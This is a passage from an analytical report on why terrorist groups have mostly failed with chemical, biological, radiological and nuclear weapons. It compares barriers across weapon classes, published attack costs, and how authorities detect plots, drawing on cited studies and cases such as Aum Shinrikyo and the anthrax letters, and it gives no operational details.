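Al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch went further than the leadership, adding chlorine to more than a dozen bombs used in attacks from late 2006 to mid-2007. The gas made hundreds of people ill, but Faddis recalled that the explosions caused the deaths. The campaign ended after American forces had killed or captured many of the bomb makers and the authorities had restricted access to chlorine. By then the branch had killed a great many people with ordinary bombs.

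Islamic State had advantages that no other terrorist group has had. After seizing much of Syria and Iraq in 2014, it had some 30,000 fighters and at one point ruled more people than live in New York City. It could tax them, and it attracted about 40,000 recruits from around the world.

Islamic State used chlorine dozens of times, mostly against the Iraqi army and Syrian Kurdish forces. Between 2015 and 2017 it also made mustard gas, though at lower concentrations than armies used in the First World War. Bergen judges that these weapons were little more sophisticated than those of the group's predecessor.

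Dass explains both groups' failures with a model in which a group needs leaders who want the weapons, an organisation that can acquire the materials, and workers with the technical ability. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State had willing leaders but struggled with the other two, so Dass expects future attacks to be small and crude. Islamic State's failure is more striking because it was much richer. But it was fighting several armies at once and used its chemicals mainly on the battlefield, so its record is an uncertain guide to what a group working in secret and at peace could do.

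### The anthrax letters

The letters that killed five people in October 2001 went to American journalists and members of Congress, weeks after the September 11 attacks. They contained phrases such as "Death to America", which seemed to point to Islamist terrorists, but the FBI eventually blamed Ivins alone. He had killed himself before any trial, so no court tested the evidence.

If the FBI is right about Ivins, the attacker already had a career's worth of practice and lawful access to a dangerous pathogen, advantages that Aum and al-Qaeda had spent years trying to acquire. *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism*, from the University of Maryland, describes him as "extremely highly trained" and his workplace as the country's premier biodefence facility. He did not have to recruit scientists, set up companies or satisfy a cult leader. Aum spent far more money and involved far more people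 in its biological attacks, but they harmed nobody.

The contrast suggests that a lack of training and access held back biological terrorism more than a lack of money did. Neither Aum nor al-Qaeda managed to buy the training or access they needed. Sufaat's experience in Indonesia fits this, since he needed help from someone who worked in a laboratory, and that person refused.

This contrast has limits. Very few people have Ivins's training and access, and a group cannot easily find one who will cooperate. His motive is also uncertain. Investigators could not ask him whether he had wanted to kill many people or mainly to frighten the recipients of his letters, so the death toll doesn't show how many people he could have killed.

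### Did the barriers stop them, or did governments?

Bergen concludes from this history that the barriers were too high. Aum had scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, and Islamic State had territory and tax revenue, but neither produced a weapon that could kill on a massive scale.

Harmouch rejects that explanation for al-Qaeda. She argues that the group had the ambition and technical ability to attack the United States with such a weapon, but failed because the United States and its allies kept destroying its laboratories and removing its leaders and specialists. She quotes Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, who credits American intelligence above all for the absence of al-Qaeda attacks on American soil after 2001. Morell was judging his own agency's work, but he was in a position to know about plots that were never made public.

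She argues that this protection is now weakening because al-Qaeda has new safe havens, American intelligence can see less of what it does, and technology with both civilian and military uses is spreading quickly. She says the group's intent has not changed.

Outside pressure clearly hindered these attackers. The invasion of Afghanistan ended Sufaat's work there, and the hunt for bomb makers helped end the chlorine campaign in Iraq. Even Aum dismantled its chemical and biological facilities in 1990, because it feared a raid after police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase.

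But police pressure doesn't explain Aum's failure well. CNAS reports that Japanese law enforcement's pursuit of the cult was "remarkably lax". A lawyer for the victims told ABC News that police could have prevented the subway attack if they had connected Aum with its earlier crimes. The cult had years to work and resumed its biological programme after the 1990 scare, but the programme still failed.

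Iraq raises another difficulty for Harmouch's explanation. American forces were hunting al-Qaeda's members there whatever weapons they used, yet the group kept killing people with guns and bombs while its chlorine attacks achieved little. If pressure alone explained this, both kinds of attack should have suffered about equally, unless chemical attacks were easier to disrupt or got more attention from the CIA. Dass, too, attributes the failures mainly to materials and technical ability, which is close to the opposite of what Harmouch says about al-Qaeda.

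Bergen's explanation therefore seems stronger for biological weapons. The two explanations are harder to separate for chemical weapons, because Aum overcame the barriers to making sarin and because American pressure and tighter control of chlorine worked together in Iraq. Al-Qaeda's anthrax project ended after about two years, too soon to show which explanation is right.

Harmouch's evidence of continuing intent is mixed. She cites recent al-Qaeda publications that reaffirm an interest in these weapons, and a June 2025 statement by Ibrahim al-Qosi, a senior figure in the group's Yemeni branch, that it was preparing attacks on the United States that would surpass September 11. By her account, al-Qosi didn't specify a weapon, and the September 11 attacks were conventional. Al-Qaeda has bluffed before, so such statements are better evidence of what the group wants people to believe than of what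 it can do.

Bergen and Harmouch disagree more about the past than about the future. Both fear that new technology will lower the barriers. If Bergen is right about the past, the main thing to watch is whether technology lowers them. If Harmouch is right, a group might succeed even with today's barriers, because governments have turned their attention elsewhere.

### Three failures are not many

Either reading rests on very little evidence. Bleek counted only two known efforts by non-state actors to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon: Aum's and the anthrax letters. He warns against generalising from Aum in particular, which he considers an extremely unusual case.

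CNAS (2011) introduced the Danzig research with a comparison to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but some are loaded. The comparison also helps with the arithmetic. Suppose that every serious attempt by a rich organisation had a one-in-six chance of killing on a massive scale. Three failures in a row would still be more likely than not:

**5/6 × 5/6 × 5/6 ≈ 58 per cent**

If each organisation had only a one in a hundred chance of success, the probability that all three would fail would be about 97 per cent. Three failures are therefore more likely under the lower figure than the higher one, but less than twice as likely. Even this comparison assumes that the three organisations were independent, although Islamic State inherited people and experience from al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch.

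The way Aum's biological program failed, though, is stronger evidence that such weapons are difficult than a count of three failures. If Bleek is right, Aum failed at the first major obstacle and would probably have failed at the next ones too, so one lucky break would not have been enough to cause a catastrophe.

People who expected mass-casualty attacks have also generalized too much from a few cases. According to *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism*, several prominent politicians and scholars predicted after the Tokyo attack and the anthrax letters that a mass-casualty attack with a CBRN weapon would occur within five or ten years. About 25 years after the letters, nothing on the scale they feared has happened.

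The most worrying thing about Aum may be its persistence. The cult failed with biological weapons in 1990 and again in 1993, and members kept working on chemical weapons in the meantime. Nobody outside the cult paid much attention to the failures. In 1994 the cult killed eight people in Matsumoto, and the police had not arrested those responsible when its members attacked trains in Tokyo nine months later.

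## How hard is each kind of weapon to obtain and use?

Attackers may lack the skill, material, facilities or time they need, or face legal restrictions, and which obstacle matters most depends on the weapon. Aum Shinrikyo could buy nearly everything its biological programme needed, but it lacked the skill to run it. Someone who wants a gun mostly has to satisfy licensing rules or deal with criminals, but neither route is likely to provide the material for a nuclear bomb.

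### Firearms

In many countries an ordinary person can legally buy a working gun. Because the gun is already made, the buyer needs no workshop and little training. Access therefore depends mostly on national law and on what criminals have to sell.

The Bondi Beach attack of December 2025 involved legal guns. Sajid Akram, the older of the two gunmen, lawfully owned six, according to the German broadcaster DW. Police allege that he and his son Naveed planned the attack for several months and practised shooting in rural New South Wales (Dom, 2025, *Bondi Beach gunmen trained with firearms before Hanukkah festival attack*). The two also threw homemade bombs at the crowd, but none exploded, and gunfire killed all 15 victims.

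Australia already had strict gun laws, which it adopted after a gunman killed 35 people in Tasmania in 1996. After the Bondi attack, the New South Wales government proposed limiting most licence holders to four guns and requiring them to be citizens. The citizenship rule would have disqualified Akram, an Indian citizen with permanent residence, but the limit alone would have left him with four of his six guns.

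The federal response also concerned licensing. A law of 20 January 2026 lets state authorities use federal intelligence and background checks when they decide who may have a gun (Australian Government, 2026). The government has also promised a national gun buyback. The Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion's *Interim Report* (2026) urged governments to finish the buyback and a new national firearms agreement. According to the government, the commission also found that existing laws had not hindered the agencies and that no urgent legislation was needed. That finding most likely concerned the powers of police and intelligence services, not the rules on who may own a gun.

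Where the law keeps guns from most people, the illicit market matters more. In 2018 the Flemish Peace Institute, a Belgian research body, published the results of Project SAFTE, a study of how terrorists in Europe get firearms. It found that terrorists' arsenals generally resemble those of local criminals. Military-grade guns were mostly limited to high-level criminals, but smuggling and gaps in European law had made them easier for others to get.

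Terrorists tended to rely for guns on criminals they already knew, often from before they were radicalised. Nils Duquet, who worked on the study, said that people without such contacts, or in countries without an active criminal gun market, have to take more risks. A terrorist's chances of getting a gun can therefore depend heavily on where they live and whom they know.

This may help explain why American attackers used firearms more often than attackers in other Western countries did. Tessler's study did not test this explanation, though, and attackers' aims also differ between countries.

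### Explosives

A bomber without access to military or commercial explosives has to make the weapon, which is much harder than choosing one. Governments control finished explosives and many precursors, lawful chemicals that people can misuse to make them. The European Union, for instance, has restricted sales of some precursors to the public since 2014.

The other obstacle is skill, which many would-be bombers don't have enough of. In START's American data, attacks with explosives succeeded about half as often as attacks with sharp objects. The bombs at Bondi failed even though the attackers had months to prepare. A failed bomb can still frighten people, and it may endanger its maker more than anyone else.

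The weapon that takes the most work does not always do the most harm. Anders Behring Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist with no formal training in chemistry, spent months on a bomb that killed eight people in Oslo in July 2011. He then shot dead 69 people on the island of Utøya, more than eight times as many. One case can't show whether bombs or guns are deadlier, and the Oklahoma City bombing killed more people than Breivik's two attacks combined.

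Organisations have an easier time than individuals because an experienced bomb maker can learn from failures and teach others. Relying on such people also makes organisations vulnerable, as al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch found when it lost the people who made its chlorine bombs.

### Mortars

Mortars are common in wars because armies hold large stocks of them and their shells. Insurgents capture these stocks or receive them from a friendly state, and often have members with military training. A country at peace has no abandoned depots and almost never lets civilians own a working mortar with live shells, so a terrorist group there would have to smuggle the weapon in or build it.

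The Provisional IRA, which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, built its own mortars. It had decades of experience and a dedicated engineering department, so it probably got better results than most groups could expect. In February 1991 it fired three shells at Downing Street while the Prime Minister, John Major, was meeting ministers. One exploded in the garden, causing a few minor injuries but no deaths. In March 1994 it attacked Heathrow Airport three times in five days. None of the shells exploded and nobody was hurt, although the attacks disrupted flights.

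An IRA mortar attack on a police station in Newry killed nine officers in 1985. But the IRA's two famous mortar attacks in London got their effect from the choice of target and the publicity, not from casualties.

It is hard to say how many people terrorists have killed with mortars worldwide, because the Global Terrorism Database (GTD) groups mortars with rockets and other projectiles in one subtype of explosives, and many mortar attacks take place in wars.

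### Chemicals, and the limits of written instructions

Chemical weapons vary more in difficulty than any other class. Ackerman and Jacome judge that attacks with common toxic chemicals require much less training than attacks with nerve agents, and they think this explains why small and medium-sized chemical attacks are the most frequent CBRN attacks. Causing mass casualties is harder. Simpler chemicals have rarely killed many people, and nerve agents require advanced skill, both for their makers to survive and for the weapon to be effective.

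Biological weapons also vary in how hard they are to obtain and use. The most common ones in Ackerman and Jacome's data are simple toxins such as ricin. An infectious agent would be far harder to produce and deliver, and Ackerman and Jacome know of no successful mass-casualty attack by a non-state actor using a contagious one.

People often assume that these barriers fall once the relevant science is public. A large literature on tacit knowledge disputes this. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up the idea in the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, apply it to biology, using three types that the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished:

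- *Weak* tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't, because they are unable or unwilling to or because it isn't practical.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is physical skill, which a person acquires through practice, often beside someone who already has it.
- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a team whose members have different specialties, and no single member has all of it.

Better manuals can help with the first type, but they help much less with physical skill and very little if a person has no team.

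The best-known evidence comes from the Soviet weapons programme. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how a Russian institute that had developed an anthrax weapon handed production to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff received extensive written protocols and samples, but they could not make the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work with them. Adapting the process to local conditions then took three more years. The whole transfer took five years, and the final weapon differed from the original.

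Stepnogorsk had state funding, professional staff, the agent, and help from the people who had written the instructions. A terrorist group would be unlikely to have even one of these.

Civilian science offers a milder example. In 2011 and 2012, scientists argued over whether journals should publish two experiments on bird flu, partly for fear that terrorists would copy them. Philip Egert, a researcher in science and technology studies, points out that one of the experiments, which was published as an eight-page article, took ten years to prepare and four more to carry out.

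Jefferson and colleagues cite studies of student teams in iGEM, an international competition to engineer living cells. The students had laboratories and help from senior scientists, but one who had hoped to do both computer modelling and laboratory work gave up the laboratory work after a few weeks because there wasn't enough time to learn the basics. At a workshop Jefferson's group held, scientists compared engineering cells to aircraft manufacture, where standard parts make aeroplanes easier to build but don't enable a member of the public to build and fly one.

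That article is twelve years old, and its account of how often experiments fail may no longer hold. Some researchers have also been trying to make this kind of skill unnecessary. Jefferson and colleagues quote the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye, who in 2009 described synthetic biology as "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". If they succeed, evidence from the Soviet era will become a poor guide. As of September 2026, tacit knowledge and physical execution were still substantial barriers even for people with AI assistance, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026).

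### Why secrecy makes the work harder

A weapons programme also needs specialists in different fields to work together, because someone who knows how to grow an organism may know little about turning it into a weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that both the American and the Soviet programmes had agents that failed partway through and contamination problems they sometimes could not solve.

Secrecy makes tacit skills harder to learn. People learn them by working together and talking openly about what went wrong, but a covert programme tends to separate people and limit what they tell each other. It may also recruit for loyalty. Iraq began with a reasonably strong group of scientists, but Saddam Hussein's government replaced many of them with members of the ruling party.

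Controls on materials can make a shortage of skill worse. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that export controls force covert programmes to collect equipment and supplies that may not work well together. Staff then have to do extra research to adapt them, which exposes gaps in their knowledge.

This evidence makes Aum's failure with biological weapons look less like bad luck. But most of it comes from states, which wanted something different from what a terrorist might want. That is one of the main criticisms of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, on which much of the later literature relies.

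Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) reviewed the book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* and praised its evidence, which includes interviews with people who had worked in the Soviet and American programmes. Egert was persuaded that no state or terrorist group has come close to causing the catastrophe that many people fear from one rogue microbiologist. Jacques Hymans, who studies nuclear proliferation, agreed that lone terrorists could not cause one. He thought biological weapons were at least as hard to make as nuclear ones.

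Hymans nevertheless complained that the book never says what counts as success. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The book dates large-scale testing of the Soviet anthrax weapon to the late 1980s, which apparently means the Soviet Union did not yet have a finished weapon at the time of the leak. Armies want weapons that work predictably and spare their own troops, but an attacker who cares about neither might settle for something an army would reject. The same problem arises with South Africa's programme, which the book treats as a failure even though the programme's main task was to produce assassination weapons and it did so.

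The failures of state programmes are good evidence that a reliable military weapon is hard to make, but weaker evidence that a cruder one is. Aum Shinrikyo also failed, even though it did not have to meet military standards, which suggests that cruder weapons are hard to make. But Aum was such an unusual group that its failure is only limited evidence about others.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and argue that analysts have overrated tacit knowledge altogether. They think people can put the elements of success in a technical project into words, so a motivated person could learn them from text. One of their main examples is Breivik, who successfully carried out complex chemical work.

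His case shows that an untrained person can sometimes acquire a difficult practical skill alone. It doesn't show how often this happens, because it leaves out the people who tried and gave up. Success with the chemistry of explosives may also be a poor guide to biology, because living organisms change and respond to small differences in handling. Danzig's research on Aum similarly found that the cult's chemists succeeded where its biologists failed.

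### How many people could do it?

Even if the skill is rare, a country with a large biology industry might contain many people who have it. In 2026, Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have the expertise and access needed to misuse viruses (*To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*). One estimated tens of thousands and the other fewer than a hundred.

Both started with a large population of trained biologists and removed those who lacked a necessary skill or form of access. They disagreed mainly about how difficult one laboratory step is and whether someone could do the work without colleagues noticing.

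Modest disagreements grow quickly in a calculation of this kind. With invented numbers, suppose that two analysts start with 100,000 people and apply three tests, all of which a person must pass:

- if half the people pass each test, 100,000 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 12,500 remain
- if a tenth pass each test, 100,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 100 remain

The second analyst is only five times as strict on each test but gets a result 125 times smaller. Multiplying is also valid only if the tests are independent. If the people with the rarest skills are also the most likely to have a well-equipped laboratory, multiplying will give too low a number.

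Olvera uses the higher estimate as a rough order of magnitude, which is a cautious choice when assessing a danger, but neither estimate is very reliable. Both also cover only one country and viruses, whereas the anthrax letters contained a bacterium.

An employer or government could conceivably monitor a hundred people, but monitoring tens of thousands would mean treating a whole profession as suspects. Under either estimate, most of the capable people probably work in laboratories with colleagues and rules, as Ivins did.

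The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon". If the higher estimate of the number of capable people is right, what those people want must explain most of the rarity of attacks. If the lower estimate is right, the small number of capable people could explain much of it.

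### Nuclear weapons and fissile material

A nuclear explosion requires fissile material, whose atoms can sustain a rapid chain reaction. In practice, this is highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither occurs in nature in a form that would work in a bomb, and producing them takes large industrial facilities that only states have built. Experts therefore doubt that any known terrorist group could make its own fissile material.

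The remaining option is to obtain nuclear material or weapons that already exist, and states guard both. Ackerman and Jacome call nuclear warheads "among the best protected items on earth". They are more concerned about fissile material outside the arsenals, and this concern is one reason governments have been replacing highly enriched uranium in civilian uses with uranium that cannot fuel a bomb. Al-Qaeda never obtained fissile material, and a group that did would still need the expertise and facilities to turn it into a weapon.

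Nuclear and biological weapons are both very hard to make, nuclear weapons because they require fissile material and biological weapons because they require skill. Governments can count fissile material, lock it up and inspect the places that hold it. They can't do the same with biological skill, which is spread among thousands of scientists who use it for good purposes. Pathogens are also harder to account for than uranium because they reproduce.

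The nuclear barrier is therefore firmer as long as states remain in control, but a collapse of government or help from an insider could weaken it quickly. An insider has already carried out a biological attack, if the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins, a US Army biodefense researcher, mailed the 2001 anthrax letters. Nobody has done anything comparable with a nuclear weapon.

### Radiological devices

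A radiological device cannot produce a nuclear explosion, so its maker doesn't need to obtain fissile material, which is the main barrier to building a nuclear weapon. The best-known type, the dirty bomb, would use a conventional explosive to spread radioactive material.

Hospitals and industries in many countries use radioactive material under licence, and Ackerman and Jacome judge a radiological device far less challenging for terrorists than a nuclear weapon. But strong radioactive sources can injure the people who handle them, radiation detectors can find the sources, and making an effective device would take technical skill. Only the largest and most sophisticated radiological attacks would cause enough harm to meet Ackerman and Jacome's threshold for a weapon of mass destruction.

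The difficulty of getting radioactive material doesn't fully explain why radiological attacks are so rare. Ackerman and Jacome cite nearly 400 cases between 1990 and 2010 in which high-threat radioactive material fell out of regulatory control. Yet in 2018 they knew of only one incident since 2012 in which a non-state actor had pursued or used a radiological agent. Lost material rarely seems to reach anyone who wants to use it as a weapon.

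### The barriers side by side

The table rates only the barriers to a mass-casualty attack, because a small poisoning can be far easier to cause than an epidemic. The ratings are rough judgements from the evidence above. Money has no column because its effects differ from those of the other barriers. An attacker has to get past every barrier listed in a row, so a single "very high" can matter more than several low ratings.

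| Weapon class | Material | Skill | Facilities | Time | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms | Low to high, depending on the country and its illicit market | Low | Very low | Low | Varies greatly between countries |
| Explosives | Moderate | Moderate to high; many devices fail | Low to moderate | Moderate | Controls on explosives and many precursors |
| Mortars | Low in war zones, high elsewhere | Moderate with military stocks, high without | Low with military stocks, moderate without | Low with military stocks, high without | Near-total ban on civilian ownership |
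| Chemical | Moderate to high, depending on the chemical | High | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Treaty ban and controls on some chemicals |
| Biological | High | Very high | High | High | Treaty ban and controls on some pathogens |
| Radiological | Moderate to high | High | Moderate | Moderate | Licensing of radioactive material |
| Nuclear | Very high | Very high | Very high | Very high | State control and international inspection |

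## What does each kind of attack cost?

Lack of money rarely prevents a conventional attack. Many attackers can pay for one out of their wages, whereas Aum Shinrikyo spent millions of dollars on chemical and biological weapons. These amounts are hard to compare because the conventional figure usually covers a single attack, while Aum's covers learning how to make a weapon.

### Published totals

The September 11 plot is probably the best-documented case. The 9/11 Commission's staff study, *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot*, puts the plotters' spending at between $400,000 and $500,000, most of it from al-Qaeda. Even after a huge investigation, the staff could not be certain they had accounted for every dollar. In 2003 a senior FBI official told a Senate committee that the hijackers had spent another $200,000 to $300,000 in cash, but the staff concluded that this was apparently a mistake.

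Estimates for the July 2005 bombings of London's transport system vary far more. Detectives first put the cost at several hundred pounds, or about $1,000, according to SpaceWar's *July 7 Bombings Cost Just 1000*. The Washington Institute's *Follow the Money* (2008) gives about $15,000. Investigators may have learned more in the meantime, but the two estimates may also have counted different things. The House of Commons' *Report of the Official Account of the Bombings in London* (2006) has a chapter on whether anyone abroad directed the bombers. This affects the cost because the bombers' own spending would not include help from an organisation abroad.

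| Attack | Published total | Source |
|---|---|---|
| USS Cole, Yemen, 2000 | About $10,000 | Washington Institute |
| United States, 11 September 2001 | $400,000 to $500,000 | 9/11 Commission |
| Bali, 2002 | Under $50,000 | SpaceWar |
| Istanbul, 2003 | Under $40,000 | SpaceWar |
| Madrid, 2004 | About $10,000 | Both Washington Institute and SpaceWar |
| London, 2005 | About $1,000 (early police estimate) or $15,000 (later figure) | SpaceWar; Washington Institute |

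Based on the early figures, Loretta Napoleoni, an economist who studies terrorist financing, said the cost of attacks was "decreasing exponentially" from September 11 to London. The trend has not held up well. On the later estimate, London cost more than Madrid, and the attack on the USS Cole, which came before September 11, cost about as much as Madrid. Costs are also likely to fall in any list that starts with the most expensive attack.

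In *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe*, a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, Oftedal (2015) used court documents and media reports to examine 40 cells that plotted attacks in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. She estimated that three quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000 and a few less than $1,000. Half of the cells raised all their own money, most commonly from members' salaries and savings. Only a quarter received support from an international terrorist organisation.

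Those estimates could be too low, because they include plots that never got beyond preparation, whose members may have stopped spending early. They could also be too high, because Oftedal used only the 49 best-documented of 123 plots, which were generally the more serious ones and may have cost more. The data also end before Islamic State's attacks in Paris and Brussels in 2015 and 2016, so they are a better guide to the period they cover than to the present.

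Low cost matters mainly because it lets more people try. Almost anyone with a job can fund a plot that costs a few thousand dollars, and the Washington Institute calls cutting off all funding for terrorist organisations "next to impossible". By contrast, the United Nations valued Aum's chemical weapons plant at $30 million, at least sixty times what the September 11 plotters spent.

Crude work on CBRN weapons can be cheap too. Al-Qaeda's poisons project had a budget of at most $4,000, which would not be unusual among the European plots. But the project didn't produce a weapon capable of killing many people, so its budget doesn't show how much one would cost.

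### The cost of an attack and the cost of being able to make one

The ratio of sixty to one compares the cost of a factory with the cost of a plot. The 9/11 Commission's staff left al-Qaeda's training camps out of their total because the camps existed independently of the plot. They accepted that the total should include the extra cost of training the hijackers, but thought that any estimate would be "little more than a guess".

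Leaving out the camps makes sense when estimating what the plot added to al-Qaeda's expenses, but less so when estimating what a new group would have to spend, since a new group has no camps, recruits or experienced planners. Oftedal similarly cautions, about the European figures, that running a large terrorist organisation is generally thought to cost much more than its attacks do.

Reason's *Terror on a Budget* quotes the Commission staff's estimate that al-Qaeda's annual budget before September 11 was $30 million. The plot took nearly two years and used less than one per cent of the organisation's budget over that time. The staff thought al-Qaeda could easily have found the money elsewhere if it had lost one source.

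Aum's plant was also valued at $30 million, so it no longer looks extravagant next to a year of al-Qaeda's budget. This comparison isn't quite fair either, because al-Qaeda did not spend its whole budget on preparing attacks. The cost of its ability to carry out September 11 lies somewhere between the cost of the plot and that of the whole organisation, and the available accounts don't allow a much narrower estimate.

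An attacker's own spending sometimes understates the cost of an attack because someone else has already paid for the means to carry it out. If Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, they probably cost him very little, because his employer, the US government, had already paid for his laboratory and much of his experience.

*Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a reader's summary of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, calls it a common mistake to think that biological weapons are trivially easy and cheap to develop with current technology.

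### Where does the one-dollar figure come from?

Some often-repeated figures have probably encouraged that mistake. The Fountain's *Biological Warfare* gives the cost of attacking a square kilometre as $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons, $600 with chemical weapons and $1 with biological weapons. Taken literally, the figures make biological weapons two thousand times cheaper than conventional ones.

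Writers commonly date this estimate to 1969 and associate it with a group of United Nations experts, but it is unclear who made it. The Fountain does not name a source. Watchtower, a religious publication, attributes the figures to "one analysis" and adds the assumption that the victims are unprotected civilians. Neither gives the calculation, so a reader can't tell whether the estimate includes the cost of research, testing or aircraft.

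In 1969, a UN group of fourteen experts, each from a different country, came close to the opposite conclusion. In a report for Secretary-General U Thant, they wrote that chemical and biological weapons were "not a cheap substitute" for other weapons, and that developing them would be an additional drain on a country's resources. They did not think anyone could estimate the cost precisely. Some countries might find it tolerable and others crippling, especially once they had paid for testing and delivery. The experts also called comparisons of the effectiveness of different classes of weapons "hazardous" and often futile.

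The group's report did include a different kind of cost comparison. *Horrors Beyond Control Of Mankind*, a July 1969 news story from the New Zealand Press Association, describes an estimate of the investment each type of weapon would require over several years. Nuclear weapons were the most expensive, while chemical and biological weapons had the same cost range. The story has no figure for conventional weapons. Later writers may have attributed someone else's calculation to the group, but this is only a guess.

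An estimate of $1 per square kilometre makes sense only as the cost of one more attack by a state that has already paid for its arsenal, laboratories, test grounds, storage, trained crews and aircraft. Anyone starting without these would need far more money. The United Nations experts similarly noted that developing, buying and operating a bomber squadron costs far more than the bombs it carries.

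Dividing by area also favours any weapon that spreads widely, even if it harms few of the people in its path. It appears to assume that the weapon will work, which Aum's biological weapons never did. The 1993 comparison of deaths per pound that Enemark criticised has the same weakness.

The UN experts' conclusion also needs careful reading, because it mainly concerned large arsenals. They believed that any developing country could somehow acquire a limited capability, and a terrorist group would presumably settle for one too. But even a poor country has public laboratories and can protect its scientists from the police, so what a government can afford may be out of reach for a group in hiding.

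### How the accounting changes the ranking

Suppose that a group compares a familiar weapon with an unfamiliar one. The numbers are invented and describe no real weapon.

| | Familiar weapon | Unfamiliar weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining the ability | $10,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Each attack after that | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20 |

On average the group would need two attempts for one success with the familiar weapon and twenty with the unfamiliar one. Which weapon is cheaper depends on what the group counts:

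| What the total includes | Familiar weapon | Unfamiliar weapon | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack, without the cost of gaining the ability | $20,000 | $5,000 | Unfamiliar |
| The first attack, with the ability | $30,000 | $5,005,000 | Familiar |
| The first success, with the ability and the average number of failures | $50,000 | $5,100,000 | Familiar |
| Each of 1,000 attacks, sharing the cost of the ability | $20,010 | $10,000 | Unfamiliar |

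The unfamiliar weapon is cheaper if the cost of the programme behind it is left out, or if a state can spread that cost over a thousand uses. For a group starting from nothing, it costs more than a hundred times as much. With these numbers, it becomes cheaper per attack only after 333 attacks, more than the total number of chemical terrorist attacks that Tin and Ciottone found worldwide over fifty years.

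Averaging the cost over twenty attempts also understates the financial risk of choosing the unfamiliar weapon. A group might have the money or patience for only five attempts. The chance that all five fail is (19/20)⁵, or about 77 per cent, so the group would most likely spend more than $5 million without a successful attack. A list of successful attacks would leave out that spending.

An attack also takes time and labour. If a familiar weapon takes two people six months and an unfamiliar one takes twenty people five years, the first requires one person-year of work and the second a hundred. Budgets leave out the work of unpaid followers, so they understate the resources used by a programme that relies on them, including whatever else those people could have done for their leaders. A long project may also outlast the conditions that made it possible, as al-Qaeda's anthrax project did.

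### Why cost per death misleads

Some writers judge weapons by comparing what attackers spent with how many people they killed. *Bioterrorism Sudden Death Overtime* (2007), a commentary from the commercial risk-analysis firm RANE, cites the millions that Aum spent on its biological programme and argues that biological weapons have been less effective and more costly than conventional attacks. This fairly describes Aum's experience, but calculating dollars per death from it would mistake one cult's failure for a fixed property of the weapon.

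The cost per death depends heavily on which attempts the analyst includes. Suppose each attempt at an attack costs $10,000, and nine attempts kill nobody while the tenth kills 100 people. Counting only the successful attack gives $100 per death, while counting all ten attempts gives $1,000. If the tenth attack had killed 10 people instead of 100, the cost per death over all ten attempts would have been $10,000.

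For real attacks, the analyst also has to choose which cost to count. For September 11, it could be the cost of the plot or the far larger cost of the organisation behind it. For London, one of the two published figures is fifteen times the other. The death toll depends on luck, medical care and what the attackers wanted. The IRA may have thought its mortar attacks on Heathrow were worth the money, even though they killed nobody.

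We can't calculate a cost per death for nuclear weapons, because no terrorist has ever used one. But a ranking without them would be missing the weapon that could kill the most people in a single attack.

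## Which preparations do authorities detect?

Police usually learn of plots from people rather than from banks, which are unlikely to notice a plot that costs a few thousand dollars. Bombs and CBRN weapons tend to take longer to prepare than shootings and often require regulated materials, so the authorities have more chances to discover them. It is harder to say how often they do, because most databases leave out attacks that police prevent.

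### People, materials and movement

People can notice preparations for an attack at three points. Relatives, informants or strangers online may hear of a plan. Sellers may report an odd purchase, or officials may refuse a licence. Border officers and airport screeners may stop a person or a weapon on the way. Jackson (2008), in *Consequence Prevention*, points out that security agencies in a country with many possible targets need to know which people to watch, which weapons to look for and where to look. A good tip can provide all of this information.

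*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) used news reports, court records and other public sources to identify the first clue in 68 foiled plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009. In 29 cases, the first clue was a report of the plot itself, usually from a member of the public or from an undercover agent or informant whose help the plotters had sought. It was a link to a known suspect in 17 cases, a criminal investigation in 12, and a report of suspicious behaviour in 10. In six of the 12 criminal cases, police were dealing with a routine matter such as a traffic stop or a parole violation.

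No plot first came to light through a report of stockpiled weapons or materials, an absence Strom and colleagues could not explain. Only one first came to light through behaviour that looked like smuggling. Materials mattered more at the next stage, when weapons or bomb parts found in searches gave police grounds for a full investigation. The counts omit anyone who gave up early because of a licensing rule or a border check, so they probably understate the effect of such controls.

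Authorities do not always prevent an attack when there are clues. There were earlier signs of seven of the 18 attacks that went ahead in the same period. In three of those seven, the attacker was already under investigation or supervision. Before September 11, the CIA knew that two of the hijackers had travelled to the United States, but it did not tell the FBI in time.

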